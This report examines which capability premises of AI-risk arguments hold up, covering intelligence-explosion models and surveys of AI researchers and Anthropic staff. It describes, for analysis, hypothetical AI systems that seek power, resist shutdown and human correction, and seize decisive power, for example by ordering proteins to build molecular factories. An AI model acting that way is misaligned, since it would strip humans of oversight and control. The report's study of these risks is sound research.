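# Which capability assumptions of AI-risk arguments AI developers share or reject

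## The capability claims that AI-risk arguments depend on

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction or to people permanently losing control of their future to machines. Most versions of the argument combine claims about what AI systems will be able to do with claims about what goals those systems will have. The claim that AI will outperform the best human scientists, for example, is a capability premise, while the claim that AI systems will try to stop people from switching them off is a premise about goals. Neither kind of premise implies the other, because a very capable system might do exactly what its owners ask, and a badly behaved one might be too weak to do serious harm.

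The capability claims in AI-risk arguments are forecasts about a technology, and the people closest to that technology work at the frontier labs. These are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In this report, "developers" means the researchers, engineers and technical leaders at these companies. They often work with new models before the public sees them, but their salaries and reputations depend on those models doing well. The report counts people who have left a lab as former staff.

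### The argument as a chain

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the argument in compact form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

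All of that concerns ability, but Good turns to goals in his next sentence. He writes that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the sentence in full in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that the e-book service Bookmate reproduces. Yudkowsky (2013) made the same distinction in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He wrote that whether an AI's rise to great power is good or bad depends on the AI's goals, and that the speed of the rise is a separate question.

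A more careful version, by a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has six steps and a probability for each. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked how likely it is that all six hold by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties, described below.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy.
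4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Most of the capability claims are in step 1. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this world model is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. Steps 3 and 4 are about goals, and step 5 is about both goals and capability, since a system that seeks power must also be able to get it.

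Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps hold, so the overall estimate is the product of all of them. He gave step 1 about 65%. A reader who gave it 6.5% and agreed with him on everything else would get a total one-tenth as large. Doubting a capability premise usually lowers the estimated risk or delays it, and only sometimes removes it.

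### Six premises about ability

Step 1 combines several claims that developers disagree about, and it leaves out Good's intelligence explosion. Separating these claims gives six premises.

| Premise | Statement | Main source | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ceiling at human level | AI systems can far exceed the best humans at intellectual work. | Good; Carlsmith | Arguments from superhuman intelligence fail, though very large numbers of human-level systems remain possible. |
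| 2. Present methods can get there | Extending today's techniques is enough; no fundamentally new approach is necessary. | Forecasts that Carlsmith cites | The danger moves to a later and less predictable date. |
| 3. Long-horizon planning | AI systems can pursue a goal through many dependent steps over days or longer, correcting course without human help. | Carlsmith, in a weaker form | AI remains a tool, dangerous mainly in human hands. |
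| 4. Automated AI research | AI systems can do the work of the people who develop frontier models. | Good | Human researchers continue to set the pace, and premise 5 loses its mechanism. |
| 5. Explosive gains | AI systems improve their successors in rounds, and each round of gains comes faster than the last. | Good; Yudkowsky | Society has more time to respond; arguments that work at ordinary speed survive. |
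| 6. Decisive power | Superior intelligence is enough to win decisive power in the real world. | Carlsmith; Yudkowsky | AI can do great harm, but people can still contain it. |

The case for premise 1 rests on the limits of the brain. Carlsmith points out that the brain has to fit inside a skull, runs on about 20 watts, and uses neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Citing Bostrom, he adds that computer processors cycle about ten million times faster than neurons fire. The argument is about what is possible and doesn't include a date.

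Even if AI never surpassed human ability, there would still be reason to worry, because software can be copied. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that fills a researcher's working day. That is enough for 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

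AI-risk arguments depend less on premise 2 than its prominence in public debate suggests. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that readers could expect to live to see his claims tested, and he says that the main arguments require no particular date. But rejecting premise 2 does more than delay the risk, because experiments on today's models are weaker evidence about dangerous systems if those systems will come from a method nobody has invented.

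Carlsmith's agentic planning condition is weaker than premise 3. He counts AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, as an agentic planner, and he does not require goals to be long-term. But his scenario depends on systems that persist in working against human correction. He writes that the damage from a crashed plane or a melted reactor is passive, whereas a power-seeking system would actively resist the clean-up. Researchers track persistence with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

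Premise 4 depends heavily on which parts of the job AI can do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) separates engineering tasks, such as writing code and fixing crashed experiments, from scientific ones, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which to test. The scientific tasks draw on what researchers call research taste, which is judgment about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. A model could write all of a lab's code and still lack this judgment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) names a lack of taste as one reason human labour might continue to limit progress, however good models become at everything else.

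Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. It becomes an intelligence explosion only if each round of gains comes faster than the last. That is premise 5, and premise 4 does not guarantee it. The economist Robin Hanson argued about this with Yudkowsky in 2008, in blog posts later collected with a transcript of a debate between them. Critics such as François Chollet still reject the idea of an intelligence explosion (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

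Premise 6 is the least technical of the six and perhaps the hardest to test. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then uses the proteins to build its own molecular factories. Carlsmith starts from the more familiar idea that humans dominate the planet because they plan, communicate and cooperate better than other animals. He also raises the good objection that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chan and colleagues argue on practical grounds that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators have to give approval.

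A developer can also accept the explosion in premise 5 but doubt the power in premise 6. For example, they might expect the "narrow" acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues model, in which AI rapidly becomes better at improving algorithms while the broader abilities that matter to the economy improve at an ordinary rate.

### Arguments that do not need an explosion

Carlsmith says he does not consider a sudden takeoff essential to the case for concern. Arguments about misuse depend on it even less. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs a sufficiently knowledgeable model, and it makes no difference whether that model came after twenty years of steady progress or two months of very rapid progress.

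People could also lose control gradually, possibly over decades. Toner and colleagues argue that as AI systems take over more of a lab's research, humans can readily understand less of the output, and competition leaves less time to check it. Chan and colleagues write that a government that automates its main functions needs the cooperation of fewer people, which makes power easier to seize.

An intelligence explosion would make these problems worse by leaving less time to deal with them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that a lab a few months ahead of its rival would have a much larger lead in ability, and that bigger jumps between models would keep society from learning from the harms of moderately powerful ones. So a developer who rejects premise 5 rejects the fastest version of the risk, but not necessarily the others.

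### Making premise 5 precise

The intelligence explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" happen depends on how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. The reaction dies out if that average is below one, grows steadily if it is slightly above one, and explodes if it is far above one. He called the corresponding outcomes for AI a fizzle, a combustion and an explosion.

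Economists have since put the question in terms of research. Let A be the level of AI software and C the total research effort spent on it so far. Suppose A is proportional to C^r. The exponent r measures the returns to research effort. Each time C doubles, A doubles r times. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as good supports twice as much research per month, so C grows at a rate proportional to A.

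Each time A doubles, the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, because the easier discoveries are gone, but research also proceeds twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three go as follows.

| Returns to research (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
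| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The table also shows that accelerating progress can take years to become fast. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, progress speeds up without limit in theory but takes more than eight years to become ten times faster. Slowing progress can still produce large gains. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through a case with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, in which progress slows from the outset but software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year.

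Estimates of r have wide margins of error. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but in two of the three the 90% interval extends below 1. Averaging the underlying figures and starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. Part of that speed comes from an assumption in the averaged figures that doubling the number of researchers working at once more than doubles progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled progress, the same value of r would give nearly two years.

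The larger doubt is whether a software-only explosion would have enough computing power, since researchers need it to run experiments and the supply would be fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the answer depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. If it can do so easily, r is unchanged. If the two are strong complements, so that new ideas are of little use until someone tests them at scale, the loop almost certainly stalls. In an intermediate case, computing power has a weight γ between 0 and 1 in producing research, and the effective return becomes (1−γ) times r. If γ is 0.25, an r of 1.2 falls to 0.9. Successive doublings that would have taken 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months then take 12, 12.7 and 13.5, so progress slows instead of accelerating.

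Nobody knows which case holds. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing power substitute for each other easily in one version but hardly at all in the other, which counts experiments near the scale of the largest models. The data can't settle which version is right, because they consist of only 27 yearly observations and rely on the assumption that research computing is a constant fraction of training computing. Past estimates of r may also be too high because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from that growth. For reasons like these, Forethought lowers its guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold.

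The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but training a frontier model can take three months or more. Ord shows that if each generation takes some fixed minimum time, growth can still be faster than any exponential but cannot reach infinity in finite time. This distinction matters when interpreting developers' statements, because definitions of "intelligence explosion" differ. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress happen in months, so a developer could expect the second while denying the first.

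Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how much improvements in AI currently raise the productivity of AI research. They find that for progress to accelerate without more people or computers, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, would have to make that research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that since coding agents arrived, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, and that this figure is rising.

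### What it means to accept a premise

Whether developers believe in an intelligence explosion has no single answer, because people can accept a premise in at least four senses. They may think it is possible in principle, meaning that no law of nature or logic forbids it. They may think it will probably come true eventually, or that it will probably come true soon, say within ten years. They may also think it is worth preparing for, which depends on the stakes as well as the odds, so a developer can prepare for an intelligence explosion without expecting one.

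People who agree that a scenario is possible often disagree about how likely it is. The workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report brought together people from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society in July 2025. They broadly agreed that scenarios resembling an intelligence explosion are possible and that preparation should begin now, but they disagreed widely about how likely such scenarios are. Carlsmith's first estimate of the chance of catastrophe was only about one in twenty, but he still called the risk disturbing.

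The evidence about developers comes in several forms, and each suits some of these senses better than others. Surveys can provide numerical estimates of likelihood and timing, though many cover the whole field rather than the labs. Interviews can show why people hold their views, but only for small groups. Company safety plans mostly show what a lab thinks is worth preparing for, and its research shows what it has measured. Essays and public interviews give the views of prominent individuals, who have audiences to persuade. Joint statements show only what their many signatories could all accept. Comparing earlier forecasts with what models later did provides a check on all these sources.

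## Surveys of AI researchers in general

Researchers who publish at AI conferences usually list an email address on their papers, which makes them much easier to survey than frontier lab staff. Most figures cited as "what AI experts think" come from surveys of these researchers. Some of the respondents work at frontier labs, but most don't. The wording of a question can shift their forecasts by decades.

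### Two dates for nearly the same event

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these surveys, from October 2023. The team emailed researchers who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues and offered them $50 for about 16 minutes' work. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that strong opinions about AI risk would not decide who took part. About 18,500 invitations went to working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Grace and other colleagues had put nearly identical questions to smaller samples in 2016 and 2022.

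Two of the questions concern when AI will overtake human workers. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what is feasible rather than what society adopts, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself essential.

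| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs and averaged the curves. So 2047 is the year when the averaged probability reaches 50%, and individual answers vary widely on both sides of that year.

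The 2023 survey's dates for the two milestones are 69 years apart, and the gap was even wider in the earlier surveys. The dates should be about the same, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that do every task better should be able to do every occupation better too. Most questions went to random subsets of respondents, so different kinds of people are unlikely to have answered the two questions.

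The most likely explanation for the gap between the HLMI and full automation dates is a framing effect, in which the way a question is presented, rather than its subject, changes people's answers. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before dating full automation, respondents also had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Working through hard cases may make full automation seem further off. Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the study adds that some respondents may have considered physical work only when thinking about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

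Forecasts for a single milestone also depend on the form in which respondents answer. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance by 2040, and the second group's implied a 50% chance by 2057. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting curves to the answers and averaging those curves also require judgment calls.

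This makes it easy to exaggerate or hide a disagreement between developers and the rest of the field. A lab leader's forecast of human-level AI in 2030 is 17 years earlier than one of these dates, 2047, and 86 years earlier than the other, 2116.

Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, as long as the wording stays the same. The date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, with even odds of HLMI by 2060. After the 2022 survey, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 figures appear to be the latest that Grace's team has published. In July 2025, Grace replied to a forum question, AlexChalk's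 *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon".

### Automated research and the intelligence explosion

Respondents in 2023 expected their own job to be among the last automated. They predicted that AI researchers would be automated later than surgeons, and even later than the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is inconsistent if HLMI covers every task. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation likely to be among the last automated, respondents most often named one in computing and mathematics, ahead of the natural and social sciences and healthcare. They may see difficulties in their own work that they miss in other jobs, or they may overestimate how hard their own work is.

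Respondents were less cautious about individual AI research tasks. They gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI system could download an open-source language model and improve it without help. They put replicating a published machine-learning study 12 years away, and carrying out a new study and writing a high-quality paper about it 19 years away. This ordering resembles the distinction Toner and colleagues draw between engineering and scientific tasks. The evidence on premise 4 therefore depends on whether one counts individual research tasks or the whole job.

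For premise 5, Grace and colleagues summarised the argument for an intelligence explosion and asked how likely it was to be "broadly correct". The summary supposes that AI systems do nearly all research and development. It then claims that the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median answer was "about even chance", a band that runs from 41% to 60%. Other questions asked what would happen once HLMI exists:

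- Respondents gave a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress within two years of HLMI, and 80% within thirty.
- They gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty.

The second pair is the survey's closest match to premise 1, since "vastly better than humans" is a much higher standard than doing a job better and more cheaply. The median respondent thought that AI would probably meet that standard eventually, but not quickly. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but considered one a substantial possibility.

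The question about the argument itself is well designed in that it takes the automation of research for granted, so a respondent can doubt premise 4 and still judge premise 5. But the argument is easier to accept than premise 5 in one way, because it claims only that the loop *could* cause the speed-up, and harder in another, because the speed-up has to reach technology in general within five years. Respondents might well reject the argument if they expect the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues model, where algorithms improve rapidly and most other things don't, or if they accept premise 5 but expect the acceleration to build up over more than five years.

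The medians on these questions hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. One rose from 50% to 60%, and the others stayed the same. So the progress that brought the forecast date of HLMI 13 years closer did not make the typical respondent expect events to move faster after it. The stability is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because one question offered only five broad bands and people tend to answer the others in round numbers. Only about 300 people answered each question in 2023.

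The same survey also asked respondents to estimate, for each of five inputs, how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if that input had been half as large. They thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least if researchers' effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. If they are right, a software-only explosion, in which automation multiplies researchers' effort but the stock of computers stays the same, is less likely. However, suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues think that some misunderstood the question.

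### Whether present methods are enough

The best-known evidence against premise 2 is a survey of 475 people from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. AAAI (2025) published the survey in March 2025 alongside a report by a presidential panel on the future of AI research. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

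According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel's 24 researchers gave as reasons for doubt that current systems struggle with long-term planning, can't keep learning after training, and lack humans' memory for specific episodes. They also saw gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. Long-term planning is premise 3, so these researchers' doubts about present methods and about long-horizon planning partly overlap.

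Scaling is only one way to extend a technique. A respondent could think that more data and computing power won't be enough, but that a few years of ordinary improvement on the same foundations will be. That person would count among the 76% and still accept premise 2 as the first section states it.

A smaller survey of 111 AI experts, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked the broader question and got a similar answer. Only 27% agreed that "existing ML [machine learning] paradigms can produce AGI", where AGI means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The other 73% either disagreed or chose the neutral midpoint, but the average answer was 2.5 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so opinion leaned towards disagreement.

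Field also collected written comments, which give some idea of the reasons for respondents' views. One respondent thought no neural technique could produce AGI. Another wrote that current language models have broad understanding but lack the depth and reasoning to produce new knowledge. Several objected to forecasts that extend a trend line. One pointed out that extending the trend in computer chips the same way would eventually predict transistors smaller than the smallest length physicists recognise.

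None of this conflicts with the HLMI forecasts. Someone who believes that AGI needs a new idea can still see a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 if they expect someone to find that idea by then.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Field mainly wanted to know why experts disagree about catastrophic risk. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. The table gives average agreement with six of his nine statements on the same five-point scale.

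| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
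| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fall into two clusters. Respondents who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off, and that others overstate the risks. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive towards self-preservation and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. At least 19% of respondents hold two views that seem to conflict, since 42% think AGI is too distant to worry about and 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some of them may be thinking of catastrophes that don't involve AGI. One respondent wrote that the pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically.

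Many respondents did not know the concepts that the risk arguments rely on. One is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Field found that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and that 21% knew it at least fairly well. Those who knew more were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (a correlation of −0.23). The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew that topic well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

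Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. It is just as plausible that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read the research. The sample also includes a few professional safety researchers, who are both well informed and worried, and in a group this small they could produce much of the correlation.

Field's experiment gives the information theory little support. Between two rounds of the same questions, each participant read one of four short texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A short text is a weak test of the effect of real familiarity, however. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey, with the same ambiguity. People who had thought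 a lot about the matter gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, against 5% for those who had thought little about it.

The "tool" cluster is also hard to translate into the six premises. Someone who calls AI a tool may doubt that it will ever carry out long plans, which means rejecting premise 3. Or they may expect it to plan very well but have no wishes of its own, which means accepting the capability and rejecting the claim about goals. Field's statement about "goals or drives" does not distinguish between these views. Field, Douglas and Krueger later addressed capability more directly in interviews with 25 researchers.

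### Forecasts from a standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, has asked the same group of people questions about AI every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three rounds. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders. The panel also includes "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

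Survey wording can mislead readers as well as respondents, as an early result from the Forecasting Research Institute shows. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually judge each one closest to what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The Institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and changed the text after readers objected in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. An expected share of the panel can differ greatly from a probability. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all see no chance of a "rapid" majority.

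The eighth round, in April and May 2026, covered AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

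The "if" is easy to lose when people quote the date. Even odds by 2050, given an 80% chance that it happens at all, amount to about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

Oddly, this date is later than the 2047 estimate from Grace and colleagues. Their milestone should be harder to reach, since it also covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, and the panel answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The later date does not show that experts have become more sceptical since 2023, because the panel contains different people and they were forecasting a future vote rather than the technology itself. Between 2025 and 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will matter to society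 by 2040.

The same round contains the most direct evidence on premise 3 in any of these surveys. Participants forecast the time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures on software tasks. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The superforecasters said 2028, and members of the public said 2037. For the end of 2026, the experts expected a time horizon of 3.4 hours at that success rate, up from 1.5 hours when the round opened. Before the round closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

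The experts on this panel accept that time horizons will keep growing, though over several months the horizons grew faster than they expected. Premise 3 is a stronger claim than their forecasts, because an agent that succeeds at well-defined software tasks might still fail at a longer project for which nobody has defined success.

### How much these samples reveal about developers

Grace and colleagues, Field and AAAI all distinguish industry from academia, but their industry category covers everyone from a researcher at OpenAI to an engineer who builds credit models for a bank. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 update gives one median for all its experts, so readers can't separate the views of any lab staff among them from those of economists and policy researchers.

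Any difference between industry and academia is small. Grace and colleagues found that both groups gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and that industry respondents put slightly more weight on good outcomes. Those questions are about consequences, so the answers reveal little about respondents' views on capability. Grace and colleagues also tested whether characteristics including sector were linked to predictions of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, and most were not, to a statistically significant degree.

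In Field's table, industry respondents agreed no more strongly than academics that existing paradigms can produce AGI, and they were the group most inclined to see future AI as a tool. This is some evidence against the assumption that everyone who builds AI for a living expects a great deal from it. But Field's career percentages match 14 industry respondents out of 86, which suggests that some participants skipped the question. An average from 14 people can easily be off by half a point in either direction, and industry and academia differ by only about a tenth of a point on whether existing paradigms can produce AGI. The safety researchers, who were the most confident in present methods, seem to have numbered only seven or eight.

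The AAAI survey has more respondents from companies, but its headline figure doesn't show what they think about scaling. About 19% of the 475 respondents, or roughly 90 people, came from companies. If everyone answered the scaling question, about 114 people (24%) did not call success unlikely. That group is large enough to include every corporate respondent, though it surely doesn't.

Survey averages hide the views of small groups. Suppose that 5% of a sample works at frontier labs, and that 80% of them think present methods are enough, compared with 20% of everyone else. The overall figure would be 23%, three points higher than if the lab staff had agreed with everyone else. That difference is within the margin of error for most of the samples here.

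These surveys also underrepresent developers. Grace and colleagues invited only people with a recent paper at one of six venues, which excluded engineers who train frontier models but don't publish. Using public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, they found that people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. More than a decade ago, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller told the hundred most cited people in AI that the results would reflect researchers' views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". Response rates of 10% and 15% are normal for surveys of this kind, but far below that standard.

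The respondents in these samples know the technology, but most have neither developers' early access to models nor their stake in a lab's success. If developers are more confident about a premise than the field as a whole, the cause could be better information, self-interest, or the fact that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join a frontier lab. Separating those explanations requires answers from people inside the labs, and Anthropic has begun to collect some from its own staff.

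## Surveys of staff inside the labs

The largest published survey of staff at a frontier lab appears to be Anthropic's survey of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 1,334 Anthropic employees with those of 10,980 US adults. The survey was meant to explain why forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ so much, not to test arguments about catastrophic risk, but some of its questions come close to premise 1 (no ceiling at human level) and premise 4 (automated AI research).

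### How Anthropic ran the survey

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the full report, explains that the two polls used somewhat different methods. The pollster Morning Consult questioned US adults between 11 and 23 August 2026, using an online panel that people volunteer to join. Sacher and colleagues weighted those answers to match the adult population by age, education, income and other characteristics. Anthropic polled its own staff from 9 to 12 August and did not weight the answers. The staff sample covers every department, so some respondents are not developers. All staff respondents answered about 2030, while half the US adults answered about 2027 instead.

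US adults could also answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The published percentages for US adults leave out those who answered "don't know", which makes the public look more confident than it is. At those rates, if 39% of the adults with an opinion expect something, only 31% to 34% of all adults do.

*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 3,500 employees in October, which suggests that a little under 40% took part. The true response rate may be higher, because Anthropic was growing and probably had fewer staff in August. This is much higher than the 10% and 15% that Field and Grace's team achieved among AI researchers in general, but the employees who answered could still differ from those who didn't. If 91% of respondents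 expected something and only half of the remaining staff did, the figure for the whole company would be about 66%.

### What staff expect by 2030

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of one's own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers only) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of one's own current work by 2030 | 5% (workers only) | over half |
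| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% (AI users at work only) | 59% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The discovery question was the hardest item in a list of eight tasks that began with everyday emails. For each task, respondents said when AI would be able to do it as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use AI for it. The gap of 52 percentage points is the clearest disagreement in the survey, since both groups were judging the same achievement. Public opinion may be moving. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 US adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question.

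Most of the staff who responded therefore accept something close to premise 1. They may not accept all of it, because a Nobel-level discovery is about the best that human scientists do, and premise 1 is that AI can go far beyond that. The question also doesn't specify how much help people may give, and a system that makes a discovery after human scientists have chosen the problem and designed the experiments is less impressive than one that does everything itself.

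The date also matters for premise 2. Someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery within about four years presumably thinks that present methods, or modest extensions of them, will be enough, or they might expect AI to help find new methods in that time. Either view seems far more optimistic than that of respondents to the AAAI survey, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Both results can be right, though, because a system could make one great discovery and still be unable to do most jobs.

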